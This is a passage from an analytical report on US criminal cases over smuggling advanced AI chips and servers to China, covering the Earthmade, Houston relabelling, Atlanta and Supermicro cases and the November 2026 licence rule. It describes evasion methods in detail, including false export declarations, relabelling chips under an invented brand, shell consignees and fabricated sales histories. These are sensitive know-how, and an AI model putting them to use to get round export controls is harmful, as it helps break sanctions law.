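BIS had also received an anonymous email in early 2024 saying that English's company was taking part, or trying to take part, in shipping controlled goods on to China. The sender attached screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others about setting up the deal. The published accounts do not identify the sender.

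The arrests came two years later. On 13 February 2026, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport after a flight from Rome and kept Kelly's laptop and phone. Prosecutors obtained the complaints five weeks later. Steven Schrank, a Homeland Security agent, said law enforcement and industry had worked together to "disrupt a sophisticated scheme". But according to the government, both orders had already failed in 2024, the first after routine questions from the two companies. The charges don't require any server to have been shipped, because conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime.

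### What the messages show about intent

The orders and certifications show what English told the seller. To show that the three knew it was false, prosecutors rely largely on messages, many of them from "GPU Partnership", a WhatsApp group on Kelly's phone.

In June 2023, four months before the first order, Kelly told English in the group that "they", presumably a supplier, needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. Kelly compared the company with CDW, a large American IT reseller that has a good website and publishes its earnings. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." The Department of Justice interprets this as a discussion of "fake" corporate material to help with the purchases. If that is right, the faked details seem to have been about English's own company, which Kelly was asking about, rather than a Thai customer.

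The sentence is also strange. "I gave these weeks ago" would be a normal answer to someone asking for more details, and English made many typing errors in other messages, so a defence lawyer might well argue that "fake" was a typo. The remark still hurts English's defence, but it is weaker evidence than a headline would suggest.

In July, Zheng posted in the same group about what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors say this shows that all three knew where the servers were going. It shows that they were interested in the Chinese market, but a price quoted in July may have been for chips that were legal to sell there. Gerut lists the A800 among the chips they wanted, and Nvidia had designed the A800 for Chinese customers and could sell it to them without a licence until the autumn of 2023.

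Another message may help English's case. According to CRN, English wrote that the chips were "like gold", that the suppliers were very strict about who got them, and that the one condition was that nothing illegal was going on. English added, "ill want that in writing". The message could have come from a distributor who didn't know the truth, or from one who suspected it and wanted cover. Its date and the reply would help show which, but CRN gives neither.

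In March 2024, between the two orders, Kelly sent Zheng a draft message for recruiting new partners. The draft described China, where they had a few customers, as "a banned country for distribution" and promised millions of dollars in profit per order. Partners could find customers or act as a "pass through partner" for the Chinese ones. Zheng answered 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Zheng explained that the lines about China had to be removed because they would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly pointed out that other people had already heard much the same thing, Zheng replied that they were only talking and "no one can hold it as evidence".

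It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this, because the draft sets out the plan and Zheng's correction gives an illegal reason for hiding it. Kelly was also careless to put the plan in writing for strangers, and had apparently told some people about it already.

It is less clear how much the exchange proves against English. The Department of Justice describes it as messages between Kelly and Zheng, and Gerut places it on WeChat, a different app from the one the group used. CRN presents it as part of the group's messages. If the first two accounts are right, English, who signed both certifications, may never have seen the clearest statement of their purpose. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the June and July messages and on the request to add Zheng to the compliance thread. A jury could read that request in English's favour, since someone knowingly hiding a Chinese customer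 would be unlikely to introduce a partner from Hong Kong to the people running the compliance checks.

English's attorney declined to comment to Gerut, Kelly did not respond, and Gerut could not reach Zheng. The government had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges, and the published accounts of the case do not include its decision.

### Why other false statements got through

The seller had English's first certification on file from October and still accepted more than $20 million in January, so the form alone did not stop or delay anything. The order failed when two companies compared the form with evidence English did not control: who was on an email thread, and whether anyone in Thailand could confirm the purchase. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence "works well", which is fair for these two orders.

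But in the same period, ALX was allegedly buying more than 200 H100s from Supermicro for customers it said were in Singapore and Japan. If Supermicro was also English's seller, its checks caught English's scheme but missed ALX's. One possible reason is that the chipmaker also reviewed English's order, while no account of the ALX case mentions a review by the chipmaker. The ALX purchases were also far smaller and may have attracted less attention.

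In other cases, the suppliers handed over the goods. Hsu, who has pleaded guilty in Houston, bought from a North Carolina supplier, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). In Singapore, prosecutors allege that three men lied to server makers about who would use the machines. The New York case differs most from the Atlanta case because the declared end user in New York took delivery, allegedly produced false leases and records when the seller asked questions, and allegedly had help from inside the manufacturer. As far as the complaint shows, English had no such help, and the chipmaker could not verify the Thai company at all.

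BIS would now have to consider the declared user in an order like English's before the servers left, because the November 2026 rule covers Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters who use the rule's exception for US-headquartered users must report those transactions.

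## Misdescribed goods and Southeast Asian consignees in shipping records

English's orders fell through before the seller released any servers, so nobody had to declare their contents or destination to US customs. In other cases the seller released the hardware, and whoever shipped it abroad had to declare both in an official filing. In the Earthmade case, the largest American case after the one in New York, prosecutors say the declarations were false and that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore.

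### What an export declaration contains

American exporters have to file a declaration for most goods worth more than $2,500, and for anything that needs a licence, whatever its value. The declaration goes into the Automated Export System, a government database that customs officers use to choose cargo for inspection. A freight forwarder often files it for the exporter, relying on what the exporter has told it.

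The exporter describes the goods in words and with a standard commodity code, gives their quantity and value, and adds an export control classification number, which shows officials which rules apply. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and many of the computers that contain them come under 4A090. A false description hides what is in the box, as "adapter modules" and similar phrases allegedly did in Houston. An exporter can also correctly declare a GPU but give the classification number for a less powerful one. Prosecutors seem to allege roughly this about ALX's December 2024 shipment. Understating the value could also hide advanced hardware, because one AI server can cost more than $250,000 and very few other computers do. The government's announcements of the American cases rarely mention false values.

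The exporter also names the ultimate consignee, who is supposed to receive the goods at the end of the trip, and any intermediate consignee, such as a forwarder that handles them on the way. Naming a forwarder as the ultimate consignee hides the customer behind it. The destination is the country where the goods will be used, as far as the exporter knows when they leave. An exporter who believes the servers will stay in Malaysia can therefore truthfully list it as the destination, but one who knows they will continue to China cannot, even if the plane lands in Kuala Lumpur.

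The exporter also cites a licence or states that none is required, and whether that statement is right depends on the other entries. The same server may need a licence for one country and not for another, so an exporter who lies about the destination can describe the server truthfully without revealing that it needs a licence. An honest exporter to Malaysia had no reason to misdescribe a server, so if investigators open a crate and find that the description is wrong, that is useful evidence of intent.

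### Why Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand recur

The first chip rule, in October 2022, was mainly about China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. An exporter could therefore declare a server for Kuala Lumpur, state that no licence was needed, and have papers that looked valid. The papers allegedly looked valid in the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, which is probably the Earthmade case.

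Sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in Southeast Asia did need a licence, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to 17 November 2023. For most of the period in these cases, a shipment to Malaysia was lawful without a licence only if the servers were going to stay there or move on to another permitted destination, and the company receiving them was not Chinese-owned.

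Under the export regulations, goods that only pass through a country count as exported to the place they are going to. An exporter who plans from the start to send servers to China through Malaysia therefore breaks the law when the servers leave Los Angeles. If a Malaysian buyer decides on its own to resell them to China, the offence is the re-export, and the American exporter may have done nothing wrong. The paperwork could look identical in both cases, so prosecutors rely heavily on payments and messages to show what the exporter knew at the time.

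Transit through Malaysia also divides the evidence between two governments. The US export declaration covers the flight to Kuala Lumpur, but any papers for the next flight are in Malaysia. US agents can see from their own records that 27 servers left the country, but they need help from Malaysian officials or someone involved to learn where the servers went next.

Southeast Asia is also a plausible destination for AI servers. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data-centre industry as "booming", and most of the demand there is presumably real. A customs officer would have had little reason to question a pallet of servers bound for Malaysia.

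### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui, also known as Yiu Kong Lui, owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, east of Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted Lui, 38, on 29 September 2026, and agents made the arrest two days later. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to violate the export-control laws, smuggling goods out of the country, and conspiracy to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison and the smuggling count up to 10.

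Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through Earthmade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and then re-exported them to China without licences. They also allege that the group submitted false documents naming permitted end users and destinations. Kovar reports no claim that Earthmade misdescribed the servers themselves, which the group would not have needed to do if the declared destination was Malaysia.

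As a cover, Earthmade was much closer to ALX than to Janford. Its website offers Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model, and it also appears to resell Nvidia products, including a GPU. A business like that has an obvious reason to buy AI servers. The government has not said who made the servers in the indictment. When Kovar phoned Earthmade for comment, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg".

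#### The money from Malaysia

Between January and October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, about 45 times what prosecutors have traced from China to the Tampa defendants. These payments make up less than three-fifths of the $300 million total. The rest may have come in during 2023 or from other payers, perhaps in Singapore.

Earthmade's bank records would not have shown the mismatch that the agent found at ALX, because the money came from the region where the servers were going. But they show two shipping companies sending an American reseller enough money to equip a large data centre, which is unusual. The companies were most likely passing on a customer's money. That customer might not have been Chinese, so prosecutors still need evidence connecting the payments with China.

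#### The 27 servers

In one transaction, prosecutors say, Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China.

The price works out to about $281,000 per server, slightly more than the $266,330 on the purchase order in the Atlanta case. The published accounts do not give the model, but that price was normal for a machine with eight H100s at the time. If these were H100 servers, the consignment held 216 accelerators, with about 1.7 times the combined processing performance of the 400 A100s that Janford allegedly got to China. At the same price, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers, or more than 8,000 accelerators. The real number could be quite a bit lower because the $300 million may include Earthmade's markup.

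The remark to the Malaysian official is the only published evidence about the second leg of the journey. It is fairly credible because the speaker was allegedly part of the scheme and had no obvious reason to invent a Chinese buyer, but it may be harder to use in court. American judges generally admit a conspirator's out-of-court statement against the others only if it was made during the conspiracy and to further it. A remark meant to satisfy an official's questions might qualify, but a confession after the event probably would not. Without the remark, prosecutors would need the co-conspirator's testimony, Malaysian shipping papers, or Lui's own messages.

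The exchange also suggests that a Malaysian official was asking about these servers. It isn't clear whether the inquiry prompted the American investigation or resulted from it.

#### Who was the buyer?

The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, as saying that Lui had allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. This is a much stronger claim than a sale to a "China-based buyer", which could be an internet company or a broker. Investigators may have undisclosed evidence of a state customer, but an official's remark in a press release is weaker than an allegation in the indictment, and Rozhavsky may have been speaking loosely.

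Bill Essayli, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, described the method as "false paperwork and shipments through third countries". These claims are still allegations.

### Did the smugglers split their shipments?

The cases contain many separate consignments, but their sizes vary enormously, which suggests that smugglers did not always divide large orders into small parcels to avoid attention.

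| Case | Consignments | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ALX | At least 21 | Tens of millions of dollars in total |
| Janford | Four, two of them stopped | 400 A100s in two loads, then ten HPE machines and 50 H200s |
| Earthmade | One described individually | 27 servers for $7.6 million, out of more than $300 million |
| Atlanta | None shipped | Orders for 750 and 500 servers |
| New York | Number not given | More than $510 million diverted in about three weeks |

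The shipments in these cases look more like repeat business than divided orders, and the announcements and published accounts do not include an allegation that anyone split an order to avoid notice. ALX allegedly traded for almost three years, and its 21 shipments in that time average fewer than one a month. Janford's four exports involved different products, so they were probably separate orders. In the Earthmade example, one order for 27 servers seems to have become one shipment to one city. If all of Earthmade's consignments were that size, there would have been about 40 of them, which would fit the allegation that its customers sent money month after month.

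The New York figures, by contrast, suggest that the smugglers weren't trying to keep each load inconspicuous, because they moved servers so quickly. Even at $500,000 each, $510 million worth is more than 1,000 servers in a few weeks.

Splitting shipments also helps chip smugglers less than splitting deposits helps money launderers. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so launderers break up their deposits to stay below the limit. But a single H100 costs roughly ten times the $2,500 at which an export declaration becomes compulsory, so even a one-chip parcel requires a filing. Each extra shipment adds another record, and in the ALX case the agent used a run of more than 20 similar shipments to show a pattern.

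Smugglers may still have split orders deliberately. To prove it, prosecutors would want to show one order and one payment behind several consignments sent close together, ideally with a message explaining why. Limited supply could also explain almost any such pattern, because AI servers were scarce in 2023 and 2024 and resellers often had to buy whatever was available.

### The November 2026 licence rule

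On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department closed the legal gap that had made shipping papers with Southeast Asian consignees look valid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the day it was published, requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The bureau cites an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

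The main exemption, which has reporting requirements, covers chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. It depends on who receives the chips, so an American exporter like Earthmade would not qualify just by being American. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

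#### Which routes it would have covered

Most of the documented routes through Southeast Asia would have needed a licence from the start, including Earthmade's flight from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, ALX's shipments to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, Janford's exports through Malaysia and Thailand, and English's two Thai orders. In each case somebody would have had to apply to BIS, name the end user, and wait for a decision. Officials would have considered whether that user was plausible, and a Malaysian shipping company would have struggled to explain why it needed 27 AI servers.

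The New York route is less straightforward because the servers allegedly went through Taiwan first, and Taiwan is not one of the five countries. But the rule also covers re-exports, so sending the servers on to the Southeast Asian buyer would have required a licence if the buyer was in one of the four listed countries in that region. Officials might well have approved the sale, because the buyer was an established customer backed by a manufacturer.

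The rule would probably have changed little in the Houston case. If the papers describe a box of accelerators as adapter modules, the declared goods don't need a licence for Malaysia or anywhere else, so the new requirement never comes up. In these schemes generally, the rule would only have made the existing paperwork insufficient. People who were willing to lie to a manufacturer might also have lied on a licence application, although they would then have been lying to the agency that enforces the controls.

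Brazil does not appear in any of the documented routes. BIS may have intelligence about a route through Brazil that has not reached court, or it may expect smugglers to start using one. BIS also warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

#### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism is about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has the licensing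 officers and export investigators, and it will have to administer a rule that the other two agencies drafted, though this doesn't make the rule wrong.

The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, adds a political explanation, describing a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, with President Trump about to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the rule as an "important step" in closing loopholes that China had used for years.

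Morrison Foerster's legal objection concerns a different part of the rule, which covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The firm thinks BIS made "contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of that kind were lawful. The threshold in that part does apply to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't get under it by splitting the same service across several connected buildings.

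*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government was going over the details with US authorities and said it did not "condone" companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The complaint implied by "trusted business hub" is reasonable. A genuine Singaporean data-centre operator, unlike an American competitor in the same city, now has to wait for a licence because other people named Singapore in false paperwork.

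Whether that burden is justified depends partly on how easily smugglers can switch to a country that is not on the list. The drafters seem to have expected some switching, since they included a power to add countries. But officials can add a country only after they notice the problem, and the Earthmade indictment came almost two years after the last payments that prosecutors describe.

### Malaysia's own permit rule

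Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry had already announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a strategic trade permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires people to give at least 30 days' notice before exporting an unlisted item if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse it. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list of controlled items.

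When the 27 servers in the Earthmade shipments allegedly left for China, the re-export needed an American licence, but Malaysia did not yet have a permit requirement for AI chips. Today the same journey would break both countries' rules unless the exporter had both permissions. Malaysian officers can enforce Malaysian law at the airport, which American agents cannot do, and a permit application or a missing permit would give investigators a record of the leg from Malaysia to China.

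The permit works only if smugglers apply for it or are caught without it, and someone who has already given US customs a false destination is unlikely to give Malaysian customs the true one. It also doesn't address chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre and serve Chinese customers remotely, a gap that the rest of the American rule is meant to close.

Malaysia could fairly object that it adopted the kind of control Washington wanted, and the United States still imposed a licence requirement sixteen months later. Washington would presumably answer that BIS can refuse a licence before the chips leave the United States, whereas Malaysian officers have to find the chips as they leave Malaysia.

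## Relabelled chips in warehouse evidence from the Houston cases

In the Houston cases, which prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, workers in American warehouses allegedly covered Nvidia's name with that of a made-up brand. This would have disguised the contents from anyone who opened the box, which a false description on an export declaration could not do.

Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organised the relabelling, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly helped try to recover seized chips, had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in early 2026, according to The Wire China's review of the court papers. EconoTimes still described the relabelling as an allegation on 1 December 2026. Everything below about Gong and Yuan is therefore alleged.

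### What Hsu and Hao Global admitted

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business for ten years. Starting in October 2024, it agreed to buy a total of 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The company's address was a vacant office suite. The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

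Hsu and the company each admitted smuggling and "unlawful export activities". The second offence appears to be the crime of putting false information in export filings, which would mean they admitted falsifying the paperwork. In their version of the Justice Department announcement, the Houston prosecutors still wrote that Hsu and others "allegedly" falsified it, perhaps because some of the others have admitted nothing.

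The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards worth $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight accelerators and forms the core of an AI server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, and acknowledged in writing that the goods had to stay there unless the government licensed their export, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards, then sent shipping papers that called them "Computer Servers". The boards left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong.

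The description "Computer Servers" was close to accurate. The lie to Lenovo was bigger, and the shipment to Singapore contradicted it within weeks. But Lenovo would not normally have seen the export filing, and customs would not normally have seen the statement to Lenovo.

The customer for the second order was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The baseboards carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, but the matching payments are good evidence that Fortune Global was behind the order. The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen logistics firm, Shengda, controls Fortune Global, including a Shengda email address in Fortune Global's website registration.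 Neither company has an obvious use of its own for 2,400 accelerators.

Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide this order into three transactions. It is the clearest example of a split order in the American cases, but Lenovo knew the total, so they more likely split it for delivery or payment reasons than for concealment.

Nearly half the chips Hsu agreed to buy were H200s. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell that model to China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* quotes Elly Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, as saying that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time. Hsu never had a licence, so the change would not have made the exports legal.

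### The Atlanta detention

On 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents in Atlanta stopped the first instalment of the Fortune Global order. Covering Katy News reports that it contained 32 chips, but The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would hold about 256 chips and fits the order better. According to CyberScoop, the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". The boards had come straight from Lenovo and presumably still carried Nvidia's labels, so anyone who compared them with the shipping papers could have seen that something was wrong.

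Hsu kept buying but sent the goods by a different route. Hao Global arranged another pickup from Lenovo's distribution centre on 14 March, and the GPUs arrived the next day at a warehouse in New York. In *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, O'Neill (2025) says a logistics company in China had asked for them to be sent there. The American firm that ran the warehouse later stored the chips that agents saw workers relabelling.

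The Wire China concludes that the Atlanta detention forced Hsu to change strategy. The dates fit, since a New York shipping company began declaring exports of "adapter" products on 12 March, sixteen days after the detention. But Hsu may well have joined an operation that already existed. The declarations started three days before Hsu's March delivery reached New York, so the first of them probably covered somebody else's chips. O'Neill also dates the Hong Kong company's part in the conspiracy to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first order.

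It is also unclear how many of Hsu's chips Gong's workers relabelled. The Wire China counts five shipments sent to New York-area warehouses for relabelling, but some of the goods there came from other sellers. Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities and might be able to explain the connection at trial.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and, according to Click2Houston, prevented the export of roughly $100 million more. Hsu paid Lenovo only about $53 million, according to Covering Katy News, though agents put the purchases at $60 million or more in their affidavits. Most of the $100 million therefore seems to have been orders that Hsu never paid for, rather than hardware that agents intercepted.

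Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had lied about its identity and paperwork. That describes the first order well enough, but Hsu had openly named a user in Thailand for the second. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks whether Lenovo should have done more to check its customer. Visiting Hao Global's office would have been a good first check. Lenovo also released more GPUs to Hsu less than three weeks after the Atlanta detention, which it may not have known about.

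### The relabelling operation

According to the complaints against Gong and Yuan, the smugglers obtained chips through straw purchasers, who work like front buyers but don't need a company. The sellers were allegedly told that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan or Thailand.

The chips then went to warehouses in and around New York, where Gong's workers were waiting. Gong, a former IBM engineer, owned BeiBei Business Tech in Brooklyn, which provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. The workers were called "engineers" and were supposedly there to test and inspect the goods. One of them told agents that Gong paid in cash or by cheque, lent the workers a car and never explained what the labels were for. This worker had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

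Gong allegedly gave instructions in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025, a member of the chat asked for measurements so that two new labels could cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. That evening another member reported finishing all 60 units. O'Neill takes "units" to mean baseboards, which would mean the workers disguised up to 480 accelerators in a day. At the price Hsu paid for the first order, the boards would have been worth more than $10 million.

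The new labels carried the name SANDKYAN, but agents searched online and found no company or brand by that name. Label text posted in the chat on 8 May described an "adapter module" made in China, while the boxes agents saw on 13 May were labelled "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan".

The export declarations used similar words. They stated that the goods needed no licence, left the classification number blank and gave the destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's main airport. The exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Its contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. One bill of lading from March, for three pallets of "adapter groups", named the Hong Kong logistics company as the consignee. Agents believe from the description that this shipment contained Nvidia GPUs, but they did not see the goods.

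### What the labels could and could not hide

Relabelling defeats checks that compare the goods with the paperwork. An inspector who opened a carton declared as an "adapter group" would find a label with much the same words. In Atlanta, by contrast, only the paperwork was false.

Relabelling works much less well against someone who knows the hardware, because a baseboard with eight accelerators on it still looks like one. It also doesn't change the wire transfers or the seller's records. Lenovo would still know what it had sold to Hao Global and for how much, and would still have the original serial numbers on file.

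In this case the disguise failed before any customs officer had to inspect the goods. On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the American firm that stored them. The orders it received from the Chinese logistics company listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. However, the representative had watched the "engineers" at work and had seen that everything was marked "Nvidia". The representative gave agents photographs and told them that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way.

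Two days later, an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and asked one of the workers, in Mandarin, what they were doing. The worker said they had to cover all the Nvidia labels for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods on 13 May. Two bills of lading they found in the discarded packaging named a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia GPUs as the seller.

The chips also had to stay in a warehouse under their real name while people worked on them. The group chat about labels had 20 to 30 members, and the warehouse firm had its own staff. Any of these people could become a witness, and at least two did.

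The evidence of relabelling is strong, since an agent watched it and the chat contains photographs of it. What Gong knew is less certain. To convict, prosecutors must show that Gong knew someone meant to export the goods illegally, and the worker's account that Gong never gave a reason doesn't settle that. But it would be odd for an honest customer to want a famous trademark replaced with an invented one. Gong also belonged to a second chat, named after the Hong Kong company's "New York Equipment Label Changing Service", where members questioned the worker about the missing goods after the seizure.

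The altered labels did keep agents from identifying 23 baseboards, which the BIS list of detained items records as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The smugglers' own inventory, which agents obtained two weeks later, probably identifies them. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), another BIS agent's statement, this one against Yuan, gives both lists, and the totals match if the entries are grouped as follows.

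| Smugglers' inventory | BIS list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Supermicro servers |
| 14 "cards" | 14 boxes of H200s |

If this is right, the 23 mystery boards held A100s. BIS valued the hardware at about $30.3 million.

### The inspection and the $1 million payment

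The people waiting for the chips thought that the undercover agent had stolen them, and did not realise that the government had them. On 20 May the agent began exchanging messages with a man who appeared to represent the Hong Kong company and agreed to pay $1 million for the return of the chips. He asked the agent for a fictitious invoice to explain the payment, and insisted that inspectors check the goods before he paid anything.

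Yuan allegedly supplied the inspectors. Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, a Virginia data-centre services company owned by Beijing Asiacom Information Technology. Prosecutors say Yuan joined the conspiracy around 21 May. A senior employee of the Beijing parent told Yuan in a group chat that the Hong Kong company was a "best friend" that had helped them a lot. On 23 May another member asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not mention where the goods were going or anything about the Chinese side, and Yuan replied, "Alright."

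This is among the most damaging messages against Yuan, but everyone in the chat believed they were dealing with a thief, and the owner of stolen goods might well want the thief to know as little as possible. Prosecutors will need to show that Yuan understood the secrecy was about export controls.

Six inspectors, at least four of them Asiacom Americas employees, arrived on 27 May while undercover agents watched. They carried the inventory and photographs of baseboards with Nvidia labels and with the SANDKYAN labels used to disguise them. The inspectors opened every box, and the $1 million then went to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents openly detained them. One member of the chat told the others to dissolve the group and "delete everyone".

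### The cover story

On 3 June, BIS sent a notice of the detention to a lawyer who said he represented the owner, a second Colorado company. Getting the goods back now required an invoice, proof of payment and a plausible end user.

On 5 June a senior Asiacom employee circulated a document with several possible histories for the equipment. In one, a Singapore company had bought it from an American supplier and sold it to the Colorado company, which had leased it to Asiacom Americas. Another member of the chat explained how to fill in the end-user paperwork, and said to state that some of the goods were for use in the United States.

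A document from the next day listed the problems with this story. The Colorado company was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", so the group would need to give it some cover, such as a simple website, before using it. Naming the Singapore company as the seller might lead investigators to its records in SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The group had no way to explain the 29 motherboards or 100 H200 cards that belonged to another owner. The contracts, purchase orders and invoices were missing, and the group would have to write them once it had settled on a story. Another open question was whether the invented chain of sales would itself break US export rules, given that Asiacom Americas had Chinese owners.

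Yuan replied in a voice note on 7 June that if Asiacom Americas now became the customer, the dates on some documents would be wrong and the authorities "would definitely have doubts".

The Justice Department says that Yuan "directed discussions" about the story. The messages that Fox quotes don't fully support this, because other people wrote the documents and Yuan mostly criticised them. On 28 May Yuan also asked how the Hong Kong company was connected to the goods, and said that the group's response should be "based on the facts". The defence will probably cite that line at trial. But Yuan stayed in the discussion after seeing written plans to invent a chain of sales, and the quoted objection is that the authorities would notice, not that the plan was dishonest.

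### The 85 A100s in Virginia

Meanwhile, Asiacom's office in Sterling, Virginia, was storing a separate batch of 85 A100s, allegedly for the same Hong Kong company. An Asiacom employee who was secretly informing the agents told them about the chips on 28 May. Fox notes that the employee was seeking permanent residency in the United States, which the defence may bring up, but was not helping in return for money or leniency.

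The next day one of the alleged conspirators asked the employee to cut the Nvidia labels off all 85 packages and put new ones on the boxes. Yuan allegedly allowed the removal but did not want the false labels applied, because they might cause problems. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and handed them to the agents. Soon afterwards a parcel containing hundreds of SANDKYAN labels arrived from Hong Kong.

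A courier collected the A100s on 2 June. Agents found them the next day in a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. Somebody had falsely labelled them "contactor controllers" after they left Virginia. The packing slip named a German company as the recipient. The Shenzhen employee behind the Canadian exports had registered that company at a German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport.

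After the agents' visit, new paperwork listed a company in Taipei as the recipient and the Massachusetts retailer as the exporter. Several documents described the chips as "PCIE modules", a term for parts that plug into a common type of computer slot. BIS detained the shipment on 6 June. Four days later agents opened all 26 boxes and identified 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, even though the original labels were gone.

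On 14 June the Shenzhen employee told the others that BIS had asked for documents the freight forwarder could not provide, and that the forwarder now had two documents to offer. One of them was a "PCIE Module Catalogue".

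## Dummy servers in audit records and surveillance video

Prosecutors in the New York case say that the defendants put out replica servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Auditors from the manufacturer, Supermicro, and later a US official were checking whether the servers were still in the buyer's warehouses.

Of the three defendants, only the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun has pleaded guilty. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of Supermicro's founders, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of the company's Taiwan office, is still at large. Everything below about the scheme is alleged, except what Sun admitted in the plea.

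### The insiders and their customer

Prosecutors filed the indictment (1:26-cr-00100) on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later. The indictment refers to Supermicro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but the company quickly confirmed that the case was about two of its employees and a contractor.

Liaw founded Supermicro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*, Liaw left in 2018 after an accounting investigation, spent some months as president of a French server company, and returned as a consultant in 2021. By December 2023 Liaw was again a senior executive and board member. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the start of the conspiracy to about October 2023, so it would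 have begun before Liaw rejoined the board.

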